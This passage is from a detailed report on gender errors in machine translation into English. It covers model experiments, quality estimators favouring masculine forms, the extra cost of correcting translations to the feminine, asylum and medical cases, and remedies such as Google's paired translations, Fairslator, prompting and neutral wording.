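| mBART | 38.5% | 34 | 23 |
| Llama 2 | 13.1% | 56 | 25 |
| TowerBase | 12.3% | 51 | 29 |
| TowerInstruct | 36.7% | 19 | 26 |

Three of the models did worse than random guessing because they gave the same gender to both versions of most sentences. All three of the older models switched correctly between a male and a female librarian, but none produced "la meccanica" for a female mechanic. Of the pairs that NLLB-200 got right, 69% involved jobs that people associate with women. As in the worked example, a masculine clue could overcome a feminine stereotype more easily than a feminine clue could overcome a masculine stereotype.

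The last three models in the table show the effects of different kinds of training. Llama 2 is a general language model from 2023. TowerBase is Llama 2 after more training on text in several languages, including translations, and it was no better at using the pronoun. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of tasks with good answers, in this case translation tasks. It got about three times as many pairs right as TowerBase.

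Instruction tuning reduced the gender gap from 51 points to 19, but the stereotype gap only from 29 to 26. TowerInstruct was much less likely to default to men, though a job's stereotype affected its accuracy nearly as much as before. Some of the improvement for women came with a loss for men, whose accuracy fell from 78.4% to 72.9%. The experiment doesn't show which part of the tuning caused these changes.

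*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* also measured each model's starting point, or "prior bias". The researchers replaced "he" and "she" with "they" to remove any sign of the person's gender, then counted the masculine and feminine translations. Llama 2 used the masculine in 85.3% of the cases where the script could detect a gender, TowerBase in 85.6% and TowerInstruct in 75.2%. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have helped in both ways suggested by the worked example, by making the starting odds more even and by improving the model's use of the clue.

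Some of these masculine forms may simply be masculine generics, though, which Italian has too.

The researchers also examined the models' attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each of the other words when it processes a word. Each model has many attention "heads", each with its own weights. In the language models, a few heads put much more weight on "she" than on "he" when the model translates the word for the job, perhaps because it has to override a masculine default. The weight on "she" in one such head rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of this increase came before the translations improved, so giving a clue more weight isn't enough to change the output. Attention weights also show only a correlation, so they can't prove that these heads determine the gender.

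### Uncertainty when gender is open

Prior bias counts only the final translations, so a model that gives the masculine a slightly higher probability can look the same as one that gives it a probability of 1. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2025) examined the probabilities by sampling 128 translations of each WinoMT sentence.

They measured the variety of each set of translations with entropy. If p is the share of masculine translations and the rest are feminine, the simplest version is:

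H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy is 1 for an even split, 0.47 if nine in ten translations are masculine, and 0 if all are. The researchers' main measure also accounts for how similar the whole sentences are, so it can detect gender in verbs and adjectives and can go above 1. A good model should have higher entropy when the English has "they" than when it has "he" or "she".

One sentence is about a mechanic who called to say that "he", "she" or "they" had completed a repair. For "he" and "they", all of OPUS-MT's Spanish translations of "mechanic" were masculine. For "she", only 43 of the 128 were feminine, so the wrong gender outnumbered the right one by about two to one, close to the invented ratio of 9 to 5. The model was less certain when the pronoun showed that the mechanic was a woman than when it left the gender open.

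The model may have given feminine forms for "they" some probability even though none appeared in its output. The sampling method discarded any word piece with a probability below 20%, so a feminine article at 15% would never have appeared.

Adding a name that matched the pronoun, as in "The mechanic Anne", often changed how varied the translations were, even though the pronoun had already made the gender clear. In general, masculine clues made the translations more uniform and feminine clues made them more varied.

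In 2026 Staliūnaitė and colleagues added a newer language model, TOWER+, with 9 billion parameters. These are the average entropies for Spanish.

| Model | "He" or "she" in the source | "They" in the source |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| M2M100 | 1.79 | 1.45 |
| TOWER+ | 1.67 | 1.82 |

Only TOWER+ was more uncertain when the gender was open, as a model should be. It was also more uncertain in such cases in French, Ukrainian and Russian. It gave the right gender in 86.9% of the clear Spanish sentences, compared with 68% and 71% for the two older models. But accuracy and suitable uncertainty don't always go together. The older models were more accurate in Spanish and French than in Ukrainian and Russian, but handled open gender worse.

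Some of the extra variety for "they" may have nothing to do with gender, because a model can read "they" as plural, which changes the Spanish verb. The uncertainty studies covered only translation out of English. Translation into English would allow a cleaner test, because a researcher could compare the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" after a source such as "Llegó tarde".

### Programs that grade translations

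Developers often use a quality estimator, a program that scores a translation by comparing it with the source text instead of a human translation. They use the scores to remove poor translations from training data or to pick the best of several candidates. An estimator that scores masculine versions higher could affect both what a model learns and which of its translations the user sees.

*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 translation-quality estimators on translations from English into eight languages, including Spanish and Arabic. When the English didn't specify gender, most estimators scored the masculine version higher than an otherwise identical feminine one. Most also scored gender-neutral versions lower than gendered ones.

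The differences were often tiny. With one of the fairest estimators, based on the language model Mistral 7B, a feminine version would score about 79.7 if the masculine one scored 80. But a program that keeps only the highest-scoring candidate would pick the masculine version every time if the two were otherwise equal. Greedy decoding turns a small preference into a fixed choice in the same way. Real candidates usually differ in other ways, which limits the effect.

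Estimators also made errors when the gender was clear. When the clue was in the same sentence, the estimator based on GPT-4o failed to favour the correct version 16% of the time, and 1.15 times as often for women as for men. When the clue was in the previous sentence, it failed 44% of the time, and 2.64 times as often for women. Giving some other estimators a translation of the previous sentence reduced their errors overall, but mostly for men. For CometKiwi 22, the overall error rate fell from 28% to 19%, but the rate for women went from slightly below the rate for men to almost seven times the rate for men.

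Zaranis and colleagues found that feminine translations fell below quality thresholds more often than equally good masculine ones. Choosing the candidate with the highest score improved translation quality but increased the gender bias by an amount that depended on the scoring model.

In a larger test, Filandrianos, Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2025, *GAMBIT+*) had a language model translate short English texts that mention a job without showing the person's gender. The model translated them into 11 languages with grammatical gender, and each translation had a masculine and a feminine version. Turkish and Finnish versions of the texts served as additional sources. With 8,771 texts for each of the 33 language pairs, the researchers could compare individual jobs.

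All ten estimators scored the masculine and feminine versions differently. The scores favoured the masculine most for jobs such as ships' engineers and plumbers, and the feminine most for jobs such as fashion models and child care workers. Overall, they favoured the masculine more strongly. The average difference was 15% to 18% for the ten most "masculine" jobs, but at most 7% for the most "feminine" ones. These percentages are useful mainly for comparing jobs, because the scale behind them is unreliable. One estimator's average difference was 104% of its supposed range.

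Texts with more gendered words also tended to have larger differences, so each gendered word seems to add to the preference. The preference would then be weaker in English, where two versions may differ only in "he" and "she". As with the Italian test, some of the preference may reflect the masculine generic.

It isn't clear how much these preferences add to the bias of the translation models themselves. *When is more search useful?* (2026), a study of choosing translations by estimated quality, warns that the method may inherit the estimators' bias and leaves the question to future work. Neither test of estimators used English as the target language, so it is still unknown how the estimators would score "He arrived late" and "She arrived late" as translations of "Llegó tarde".

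## What harm do these errors do?

A wrong "he" in an English translation can make a false statement about a person, add to a skewed picture of who does what, and leave women with more to correct than men. Researchers have measured the effect on users only for the last of these harms, and only in translation out of English, where correcting a text to the feminine took about twice as long as correcting it to the masculine. Courts and journalists have recorded asylum cases in which a single mistranslated word counted against the applicant. One of these errors was a wrong "he", made by a human translator rather than a program.

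### False statements and skewed pictures

In the early 2010s Spanish newspapers interviewed Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science at Stanford University. Schiebinger (2014) recounts in *Nature* that when she put the text through Google Translate, the English repeatedly called her "he". She later gave "he said" and "he wrote" as examples, according to the Brazilian news agency Agência FAPESP. Spanish verbs like these don't show gender, so the program needed a clue from elsewhere in the article. Each "he" was wrong, and a reader who didn't know Spanish would have had no reason to doubt it.

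In some texts, a pronoun of the wrong gender also refers to the wrong person. Suppose a medical note reads "La paciente acudió con su marido. Refiere dolor torácico", which means "The patient came with her husband. She reports chest pain." If a program translates the second sentence as "He reports chest pain", the English note attributes the symptom to the husband.

Translations can give a skewed picture of men and women even when no single sentence is false. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues found in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (2025) that Google Translate and DeepL still used "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse when translating from Finnish in February 2025. They also give an Italian example in which both pronouns are correct, but "una professoressa" becomes "a teacher" and "un professore" becomes "a professor". Both Italian words can refer to a schoolteacher or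 a university professor, so each translation could be right in some context, but together they give the man the more prestigious job.

It is harder to show that such translations change what readers believe. Of the 133 papers that Savoldi and colleagues reviewed, 40 involved people. Twenty-seven of those were human evaluations of the output, 12 were surveys, and one was a project run with the affected community. None of these categories is a test of readers' beliefs. The best evidence is still indirect. It comes from experiments like those described earlier on French and German masculine plurals, which didn't use machine translations.

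### The cost of correcting a translation to the feminine

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, measured unequal service by timing 88 people as they corrected Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. Of these, 74 were professional translators and 14 were Italian high-school students with upper-intermediate English.

Each participant corrected about 30 sentences, half of which had to refer to women and half to men. Participants were told to make only essential changes. Every sentence needed both a feminine and a masculine version, but different participants produced the two, so familiarity with a sentence couldn't speed up the second version.

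There were three kinds of sentence. Two came from Wikipedia: some sentences showed the person's gender in English, as in "She was appointed Archdeacon of Lismore", and others did not, as in "Hatoyama worked as assistant professor". The third kind came from TED talks and did not state the speaker's gender, as in "I immediately began to doubt myself".

The table gives the results for each set of 250 sentences, with the feminine figure first. The edit rate is the number of words inserted, deleted, replaced or moved per 100 words of the corrected text.

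| Target language and type of sentence | Minutes | Edits per 100 words | Sentences changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender clear | 178 / 131 | 8.2 / 5.2 | 142 / 83 |
| Italian, speaker's gender open | 153 / 87 | 8.1 / 3.2 | 226 / 58 |
| Italian, gender open | 158 / 57 | 16.5 / 5.5 | 243 / 70 |
| Spanish, gender open | 133 / 73 | 14.9 / 5.8 | 242 / 93 |
| German, gender open | 132 / 30 | 15.6 / 2.5 | 228 / 40 |
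| Italian, gender open (students) | 128 / 29 | 13.2 / 1.8 | 242 / 38 |
| Average | 147 / 68 | 12.7 / 4.0 | 221 / 64 |

On average, the feminine versions took 2.2 times as long and needed 3.2 times as many edits. (The paper's summary has four times as many, but its own figures work out to 3.2.) The gap was smallest when the English showed the person's gender, though the feminine versions still took 36% longer. The students' results isolate the effect of gender best, because the students changed little except the gendered words.

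The ratio of times is probably too high, because Savoldi and colleagues counted unchanged sentences as taking no time, although someone had to read them. Most of these sentences were masculine. If checking each unchanged sentence took five seconds, the feminine versions would take 1.8 times as long as the masculine ones.

The researchers also estimated who would pay for the extra work if a customer hired a translator to correct the Italian texts. Under one common pricing scheme, the customer pays 35% of the full translation price per word if the edit rate is below 10, and 40% if it is between 10 and 20. Correcting an average set of about 5,600 words would cost €202.63 in the feminine and €177.30 in the masculine, a difference of 14%. Under a flat rate, both versions would cost €177.30, and the translator would do the extra work unpaid.

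The 14% depends heavily on where the price steps fall. The average feminine edit rate was 10.9, just above the threshold, but two of the three Italian sets were near 8. If the customer paid for each set separately, only the third would cost more in the feminine.

Automatic scores predicted editing work poorly. For individual sentences, the difference in BLEU between the two genders correlated only weakly with the difference in edits (−0.19) and in time (−0.18), where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation. The gaps in automatic scores reported earlier therefore can't be converted into time or money.

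### When the correction is a pronoun

Much of this extra work disappears when English is the target language. "I immediately began to doubt myself" is the same for a man and a woman, and so is "Hatoyama worked as assistant professor". Only sentences that require "he", "she" or another gendered English word could still need correcting. When the source shows the person's gender, the nearest comparison is the 36% figure, but that is probably too high for translation into English, because the best systems of 2023 rarely chose the wrong pronoun in short passages about one person.

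The inequality may remain, since all seven systems in that test were less accurate with "she" than with "he". It would affect fewer texts, but a text with the wrong gender throughout could need many corrections. For example, MiTTenS includes a 77-word English biography of an invented theologian, Suzanne Abamu, with five pronouns that refer to her. If all five were masculine, correcting them would take 6.5 edits per 100 words, not far below the 8.2 for the Italian sentences with a clear gender.

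Each correction would be easy, but replacing every pronoun automatically would cause new errors if the text also used pronouns for someone of another gender.

Finding the error is a bigger problem. The participants in *What the Harm?* could read both languages and knew which gender was right. But people often translate a Spanish article into English because they can't read Spanish, so they may not notice when the gender is wrong.

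Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors read short Spanish messages with English translations and chose which of two pictures matched each message. Some translations were misleading. For example, "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas" (I stepped on letters and signs in many languages) became "Write letters and signs of many languages", which suggests a wall of notes instead of a decorated floor. Visitors with good Spanish noticed the errors. Those with some Spanish noticed only clumsy English, and those with none didn't reliably notice even that. Misleading translations led visitors with little or no Spanish to choose the wrong picture more often.

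None of the errors concerned gender, but a wrong pronoun is likely to be especially hard to notice, because "He arrived late" is as fluent as "She arrived late". A reader who misses the error spends no time correcting it, so a study of correction times would record no harm.

### Recorded cases and plausible risks

One word can matter a great deal in an asylum case, because officials compare an applicant's statements with each other. In *Singh v. Sessions* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered the case of an Indian man who had testified in Punjabi. He repeatedly described his doctor as a woman, but the English transcript also contained "he". The immigration judge treated this as a sign of dishonesty, and also concluded that Singh had claimed to have seen two doctors. The appeals court found that the translator had probably introduced the error, and sent the case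 back for further proceedings. It didn't explain why the judge thought there were two doctors, but using both "he" and "she" for the same person could easily give that impression.

Translation software has caused similar trouble with other words. A US court denied a Pashto speaker asylum because she had said in interviews that she was alone during one event, while her written statement seemed to mention other people. A translation tool had changed "I" to "we", according to a Rest of World report (2023) quoted in Techdirt's *How Refugee Applications Are Being Lost In (Machine) Translation*. Futurism describes another case in which a woman fleeing her abusive father called him "mi jefe" in colloquial Spanish. A translation app rendered this literally as "my boss", and her claim failed.

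| Case | Languages | Translator | Error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiebinger's interviews | Spanish to English | Google Translate | "he" for a woman | none reported beyond the false text |
| Singh's doctor | Punjabi to English | a person | "he" for a woman | judge disbelieved him; appeals court disagreed |
| Afghan refugee | Pashto to English | software | "we" for "I" | claim denied |
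| Woman fleeing her father | Spanish to English | software | "boss" for "father" | claim denied |

No case in the table involves machine translation, a wrong gender and an official decision together, but each has occurred, so the combination is a plausible risk. Context's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases*, a 2023 news report, lists "mixed-up pronouns" among the errors that asylum translators encounter, but doesn't say whether they involved gender. One translator estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. Nobody knows how often the US immigration system uses such tools, so recorded cases can't show how common the errors are.

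Courts can correct a mistake if they notice it. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered the case of a woman who spoke only Mam, a Mayan language. Two translators had relayed her hearing through Spanish and English. The court found that a one-word discrepancy may have come from mistranslation, and warned against giving much weight to such minor inconsistencies. An applicant has less chance to clear up a mistake when there is no hearing. Giustini's *Women’s challenges and gender inequality implications* discusses the British Home Office's use of questionnaires and machine translation in place of interpreted interviews for some nationalities. Her article is conceptual and raises concerns about women applicants, but it doesn't count errors.

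In medicine, too, the evidence so far points to a risk. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) warns that mistranslations of material such as discharge instructions can seriously harm patients. It also describes an experiment in which tools that estimate translation quality generally helped doctors decide when to rely on a translation, but missed the errors with the most serious clinical consequences. *Neural machine translation of clinical text* lists gender errors among the most frequent kinds in its sample, though its example sentences are translated from English into Spanish rather than into English. Neither paper describes a patient harmed by a wrong "he" or "she". A doctor who is with the patient will usually notice the mistake, so the danger is greater when the reader has never met the patient or when the note also mentions a relative.

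### When a single guess matters

Many guesses do no harm on their own. If a Spanish hotel review says "Contestó enseguida" (he or she answered at once), "He answered at once" is an acceptable translation, and the receptionist's gender makes no difference to someone choosing a hotel. But if a program writes "he" in a thousand such reviews, hotels appear to employ no women. Fairslator, which makes a tool for correcting such translations, argues that constantly reading about male doctors and female nurses could affect people's ideas about who suits each job.

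That is a reasonable account of the hotel reviews, but it doesn't fit Singh's case, where the wrong pronoun contradicted other evidence about a particular doctor. It also doesn't cover every case where the source leaves gender open. Suppose an asylum seeker writes "Me amenazó", which can mean "he threatened me" or "she threatened me". "He" is a permissible guess, but if the applicant later testifies that the attacker was a woman, her two statements will appear to conflict.

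In a document used to identify a person or to check one account against another, a single guessed pronoun can do as much damage as a mistranslation. Reducing a program's overall preference for "he" wouldn't remove the problem, because a program that guessed "she" half the time would contradict other people's accounts instead.

### "Misgendering" or "gender mistranslation"?

Robinson and colleagues used "misgendering" in earlier drafts of the MiTTenS paper. They changed it to "gender mistranslation" after reviewers persuaded them that "misgendering" is most meaningful for people with trans or non-binary identities. They still think "misgendering" may be appropriate for the errors they study, but they didn't want to conflate the harm misgendering does to trans and non-binary people with mistakes such as calling Marie Curie "he".

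Other researchers use "misgendering" more broadly. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to any words for a person that don't match that person's chosen identity, and even describes MiTTenS as a test of misgendering. It distinguishes a gender mistake, which contradicts the available information, from a gender assumption, which goes beyond it. Using "they" for someone known to use "she" can also count as misgendering under this definition. The 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues uses a similarly broad definition, although Jasmijn Bastings worked on both that review and MiTTenS.

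The narrower term, "gender mistranslation", is more practical because a translation test can compare the English only with the source, not with the person described. If a Spanish article calls a trans woman "él" (he), translating it as "he" is faithful but still misgenders her. If the article calls her "ella" (she) and the program writes "he", the program has both mistranslated the gender and misgendered her.

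The same wrong pronoun can do more harm to a trans woman than to other women, because it may repeat a refusal to recognise her gender she already meets elsewhere. Sitaram and colleagues link continuous misgendering with depression, dysphoria (distress connected with one's gender) and suicidality. *I'm fully who I am* (2023) notes that such experiences correlate with worse mental and physical health, and *MisgenderMender* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2024), which surveyed gender-diverse people in the United States, describes the harm as serious. These findings concern misgendering in general, so they can't show how much harm a translation program adds.

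A program that writes only "he" or "she" has no correct pronoun for non-binary people. Besides misgendering, *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) describes a harm it calls erasure, which means making non-binary identities invisible or treating them as invalid. *What about “em”?* reports that commercial systems often failed to preserve gender-neutral pronouns in tests that included translation from Danish into English. Robinson and colleagues warn against using MiTTenS to measure the harm to non-binary people, whom it leaves out.

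## What reduces the errors, and at what cost?

The most effective remedies give the program missing information or stop it from guessing a person's gender. If an earlier sentence shows that a person is a woman, the program needs that sentence as input. If nothing shows the person's gender, the program can use "they", offer several versions or let the user choose. In Google's own tests on four genderless languages, showing a masculine and a feminine version removed at least 90% of the gender choices that the source didn't support. But a remedy that works when the gender is unspecified can make a translation worse when the source states it.

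### Matching the remedy to the sentence

"Es una buena médica" (She is a good doctor) shows that the doctor is a woman. Translating it as "They are a good doctor" avoids a wrong "he" but loses that information. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, adopt a rule that earlier researchers developed for English and Italian. Under this rule, a translation should stay neutral when the source leaves gender open and use gendered words when the source makes it known.

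| Situation | Example | What helps | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence states the gender | Es una buena médica. | better use of the clue | "they", or a choice between "he" and "she" |
| Another sentence states it | Recibió el Premio Nobel. (in a text about Marie Curie) | translating the whole text at once | translating sentence by sentence |
| Nothing states it | Llegó tarde. | "they", several versions, or a question to the user | a silent guess |
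| The writer avoids gender on purpose | Elle está cansade. | "they" | "he" or "she" |

A program has to tell these situations apart before it can choose a remedy.

### Google's paired translations

In December 2018, Google began showing both a feminine and a masculine English translation for Turkish sentences that don't specify gender. Its first method had three steps.

1. A classifier decided whether the Turkish sentence was gender-neutral. It had learned from thousands of examples that people had labelled. A list of pronouns wouldn't have been enough, because "Biliyor mu?" ("Does he know?" or "Does she know?") contains no pronoun.
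2. If the sentence was neutral, the translation model translated it three times: once with a marker that requested a masculine translation, once with a marker for a feminine one, and once with no marker. Google had sorted the model's training sentences into masculine, feminine and ungendered ones so that it could learn what the markers meant.
3. A final check compared the results. Users saw the pair only if each version had the requested gender and the two were otherwise identical. If one said "really" and the other "actually", users saw a single default translation.

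The model produced the requested gender 99% of the time, but users saw both a feminine and a masculine translation for only about 60% of the sentences that should have had both. Google estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries should have had both, so roughly 6% of all Turkish queries would have shown them.

*A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) explains that the feminine and masculine translations too often differed in ways unrelated to gender. Google therefore switched to a system that first translates the sentence as usual. If the English contains a gender that the source doesn't give, a second model rewrites the English in the other gender, and a final check confirms that nothing else has changed.

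To train the rewriter, Google made millions of English sentences in both genders by swapping pronouns automatically. When a pronoun had more than one possible replacement, as "her" does ("him" or "his"), a language model trained on English picked the more natural one. The finished rewriter produced the requested gender 99% of the time.

Google counted every gender choice that the source didn't support as biased, and measured how far each method reduced the share of such choices:

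bias reduction = (old share − new share) / old share

With rewriting, Google Translate guessed a gender in at least 90% fewer neutral sentences when translating from Hungarian, Finnish and Persian into English. For Turkish, the reduction was 95%, up from 60% with the first method. When Google Translate showed both a feminine and a masculine translation, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

These 2020 results are strong, but for a narrow task. They measure how often the program avoided a guess, not how well it translates a gender that the source states. According to Google's current help page, paired results are available for single words in several languages, and for short phrases and sentences in fewer. The feminine version comes first in English because the labels are in alphabetical order. A message tells users when only one version is available although others are possible.

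Longer text can still lead to guesses about gender. In 2025, Savoldi and colleagues entered two Finnish sentences together in Google Translate: "Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja." It used "he" for the doctor and "she" for the nurse. Google had announced paired feminine and masculine results for Finnish five years earlier, but a query about two people needs more than two versions to cover every combination.

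Spanish wasn't among the source languages that Google named in 2018 and 2020 for paired translations into English. The rewriting would be just as easy for Spanish, because it changes only the English, but the difficulty is knowing when to do it. In a translation from Turkish, "she" is usually a guess. In one from Spanish, it may come from "cansada" or "una", and offering "he" as well would then wrongly suggest that the Spanish is ambiguous. A Spanish version would need a reliable way to detect stated gender, which was the part of the 2018 method that needed a lot of data and that Google had been glad to drop.

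### One translation with several switches

Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, describe a method from Apple for sentences that mention several people. Their example is "The secretary was angry with the boss", which leaves both genders open. Instead of translating it once for every combination, the model produces one translation with a choice at each gendered phrase. In Spanish it might look like this:

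(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enfadado / enfadada) con (el jefe / la jefa).

If the three choices were independent, they would allow eight sentences, including wrong ones such as "El secretario estaba enfadada". So the model also links each choice to a person in the English sentence. The first two choices are linked to the secretary and must have the same gender, while the third is linked to the boss, which leaves four correct sentences. Since all four come from the same translation, they can't differ in unrelated words such as "really" and "actually".

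The same design would suit translation into English, where fewer words change with gender. "Le preparó el almuerzo" could become "(He / She) made (him / her) lunch".

But showing every version soon becomes impractical. Savoldi and colleagues cite an analysis by Eva Vanmassenhove and Johanna Monti in which realistic sentences had more than ten possible translations. Each additional person in a sentence multiplies the number.

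| People whose gender is open | Versions with "he" or "she" | Versions with "he", "she" or "they" | Questions to settle them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 5 |

A program can avoid the long list by letting the user switch the gender of one person at a time, or by asking for each person's gender. Savoldi and colleagues also point out that the paired results in online tools offer only masculine and feminine forms.

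### Asking the user

Michal Měchura argues in Slator's *Bias in Machine Translation* that a better model can't solve every case. In "She is our new doctor", the pronoun is enough to choose the German "Ärztin" (a female doctor). "I am your new doctor" doesn't indicate the doctor's gender, so no program can work it out, and only someone who knows the doctor can supply it. Měchura founded Fairslator and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound.

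Fairslator works alongside any translation program. It uses a set of rules to scan the source for ambiguities and prompts the user to settle each one. It then changes the endings and other affected words in the finished translation. Google's rewriter learned its changes from data, but Měchura wrote Fairslator's rules by hand, so Fairslator needs far less training data. However, someone has to write rules for each language.

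The tool works only from English, into German, French, Czech and Irish, so it can't yet help with "Llegó tarde". In the proceedings of the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies*, Měchura sets out a plan to rebuild it with support from the University of Vienna. The new version will be open-source software that could handle any language pair, with modules from other developers.

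It will also have a longer preparation stage. The program will analyse the grammar of both texts, identify names, work out which words refer to the same person, and match each part of the source to its translation. It will then look for unsupported choices, write a question and prepare the rewrites. A Spanish version would need these steps because "llegó" could mean "he arrived" or "she arrived" in one text and clearly refer to Marta in another. This is still a plan, and there are no accuracy figures yet.

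Even when the software works, asking users about gender interrupts them, and a long document could raise dozens of questions. The user also has to know the answer. A woman translating her own letter does, and so does an asylum seeker describing an attacker. Someone reading a Spanish news article in English usually doesn't and could only guess, so "they" or a visible note that the gender is unspecified would work better.

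Měchura wants professional translators to be able to accept or reject each suggested rewrite with one click, which could save them some of the correction work described earlier.

Sheets (2026) announced that Google Translate would offer alternative translations based on Google's Gemini model, with an "understand" button for explanations and an "ask" button for questions. Google presents these features as help with idioms and tone. A user could presumably ask about a pronoun too, but would first have to suspect that the program had guessed it.

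### Giving a language model more information

Supplying the surrounding text is the simplest improvement when another sentence states the gender, as ChatGPT's results in the Turkish subtitle test showed. Text length is now seldom an obstacle. Savoldi and colleagues give a typical limit of 512 tokens (word pieces) for models such as NLLB, compared with up to 2 million for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. Research has been slower to change, and 118 of the 133 papers they reviewed worked with single sentences.

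If the text doesn't show a person's gender, the user can state it in the prompt, the instruction given to the model. For example, the prompt could be: "Translate this letter into English. The writer's doctor is a woman. Use 'they' for anyone whose gender the letter doesn't show." This distinguishes people whose gender is known from those whose gender isn't, which a general request for inclusive language does not do.

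The early experiments on prompts all concern translation out of English. In *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sánchez, Andrews and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2 for a masculine and a feminine version of each sentence. The prompt contained eight examples, each an English sentence with its two translations. The feminine versions scored over 10 BLEU points higher than NLLB-200's ordinary output when both were compared with feminine reference translations, which shows that Llama 2 could produce feminine forms when asked.

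A second test used sentences in which the English made the gender clear, so both versions should have been identical and equally accurate. The table shows the share of people whose gender was translated correctly.

| Target language | Ordinary request | "Masculine" version | "Feminine" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 57.2% | 61.7% | 48.4% |
| German | 67.8% | 70.6% | 52.4% |
| Italian | 45.4% | 46.5% | 38.9% |
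| Spanish | 50.0% | 49.4% | 34.2% |

The feminine versions were less accurate in all four languages, by 16 points in Spanish. Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't increase bias, but these figures suggest that requesting two versions does harm when the source allows only one. In general text, where gender was rarely ambiguous, the feminine versions scored only 1.4 BLEU points below the masculine ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the model used context and didn't just switch every word.

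Sant, Escolano and colleagues (2024), in *The power of Prompts*, looked for prompts that would help a model use a stated gender. They translated from English into Catalan and Spanish with a small chat version of Llama 2. They tried adding examples, supplying context and having the model reason in writing before answering. Their best prompt scored 12.4 points higher on WinoMT than simpler prompts in Catalan, and 11.7 points higher in Spanish. That brought the model much closer to dedicated translation programs, which were less biased than the general language models in the study.

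Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so they show that instructions can matter but not how much they matter today. Prompting also didn't always work. Sant and colleagues cite one study in which ChatGPT kept producing biased translations from English into Italian even when the user explicitly asked for alternatives, and another in which GPT-4 showed promise at writing gender-neutral Italian.

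### Neutral wording

Dawkins and colleagues tested whether 21 translation systems choose neutral wording by themselves when it is needed. The systems had translated the sentences for a 2024 competition, from English into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic. The test sentences came in pairs. In "'You're stubborn', I said to him", the stubborn person is a man, while "'I'm stubborn', I said to him" leaves the speaker's gender open. The researchers compared how often the translated adjective was neutral in each kind of sentence:

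neutral response = neutral share when gender is open − neutral share when gender is known

All three languages offer ways to avoid gender. Spanish can translate "fit" as "fuerte", which has one form for everyone, or as "en forma" (in shape). But when "I" or "you" left the gender open, no system's share of neutral translations changed by more than 3 points in either direction. Most systems used more masculine forms instead.

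Singular "they" is a more deliberate signal, and five systems did respond to it.

| System | Target language | Neutral when gender was known | Increase with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | Icelandic | 22% | 18.0 points |
| Aya23 | Icelandic | 30% | 7.8 points |
| CUNI-GA | Czech | 20% | 8.1 points |
| ONLINE-W | Czech | 19% | 7.3 points |
| Unbabel-Tower | Czech | 19% | 7.3 points |

In Spanish, no system used neutral translations more often when the gender was unknown, although they were most common in that language, averaging 39% when the gender was known. The systems could produce many neutral adjectives but didn't use them more when they were needed. Claude's increase in neutral translations came from special endings, which in this test mostly combined the masculine and feminine forms and so still left out non-binary people.

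A translator into English has an easier job, because "they" is a familiar word and adjectives don't change. But "they" can hide whether the writer means one person or several. In "Mi colega habló con los testigos. Después se fue", the singular verb "se fue" shows that the colleague left, not the witnesses. The translation "My colleague spoke to the witnesses. Then they left" suggests that the witnesses left. In a witness statement, that could be as serious as a wrong "he". Repeating the noun ("Then my colleague left") solves the problem, but it becomes tiresome if every sentence does it. Repeating "he or she" is also tiresome, as in "He or she said that he or she had lost his or her keys."

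The ambiguity can cause further errors if someone translates the English again. Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem studied English subtitles about Cal, a non-binary character in the Netflix series *Sex Education*. In 2025, the program ModernMT translated 26 of the 36 pronouns for Cal as Dutch plurals, including all 19 uses of "they" as a subject. The researchers then showed viewers a short scene with one of three sets of Dutch subtitles, two based on human translators' choices and one on ModernMT's. Viewers rated ModernMT's pronouns the least suitable.

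Over-neutralising, the opposite mistake, means removing gender that the source states. A program that always wrote "they", even for Marie Curie, would do well on a test that counts only unsupported gender choices, as Google's did, but its pronouns would never show whether someone is a woman or a man. A fair test also has to include sentences that state a gender.

### When the source itself is neutral

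Some writers avoid gender on purpose. In Spanish, they can use ordinary wording such as "con sordera" (with deafness), or newer forms ending in "-e". Savoldi and colleagues give "profesore" (teacher) beside "profesor" and "profesora", and "niñe" (child) beside "niño" and "niña". "Elle está cansade" uses "elle" instead of "él" (he) or "ella" (she), and its natural English equivalent is "They are tired" when the person uses "they". A program could mistake "cansade" for a misspelling of "cansado" or "cansada".

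Lardelli (2026) examined how systems handle such forms between German and Italian. The source was *Schwindel*, a novel by Hengameh Yaghoobifarah in which the character Delia has the German pronouns "dey" and "demm", modelled on "they" and "them". Twelve translation students in Padua used dedicated translation programs (mostly DeepL) for one passage and chatbots (mostly ChatGPT) for another. Lardelli classified the translation of every word that needed neutral treatment.

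| Result in Italian | Translation programs (192 items) | Chatbots (225 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine form | 29.2% | 32.9% |
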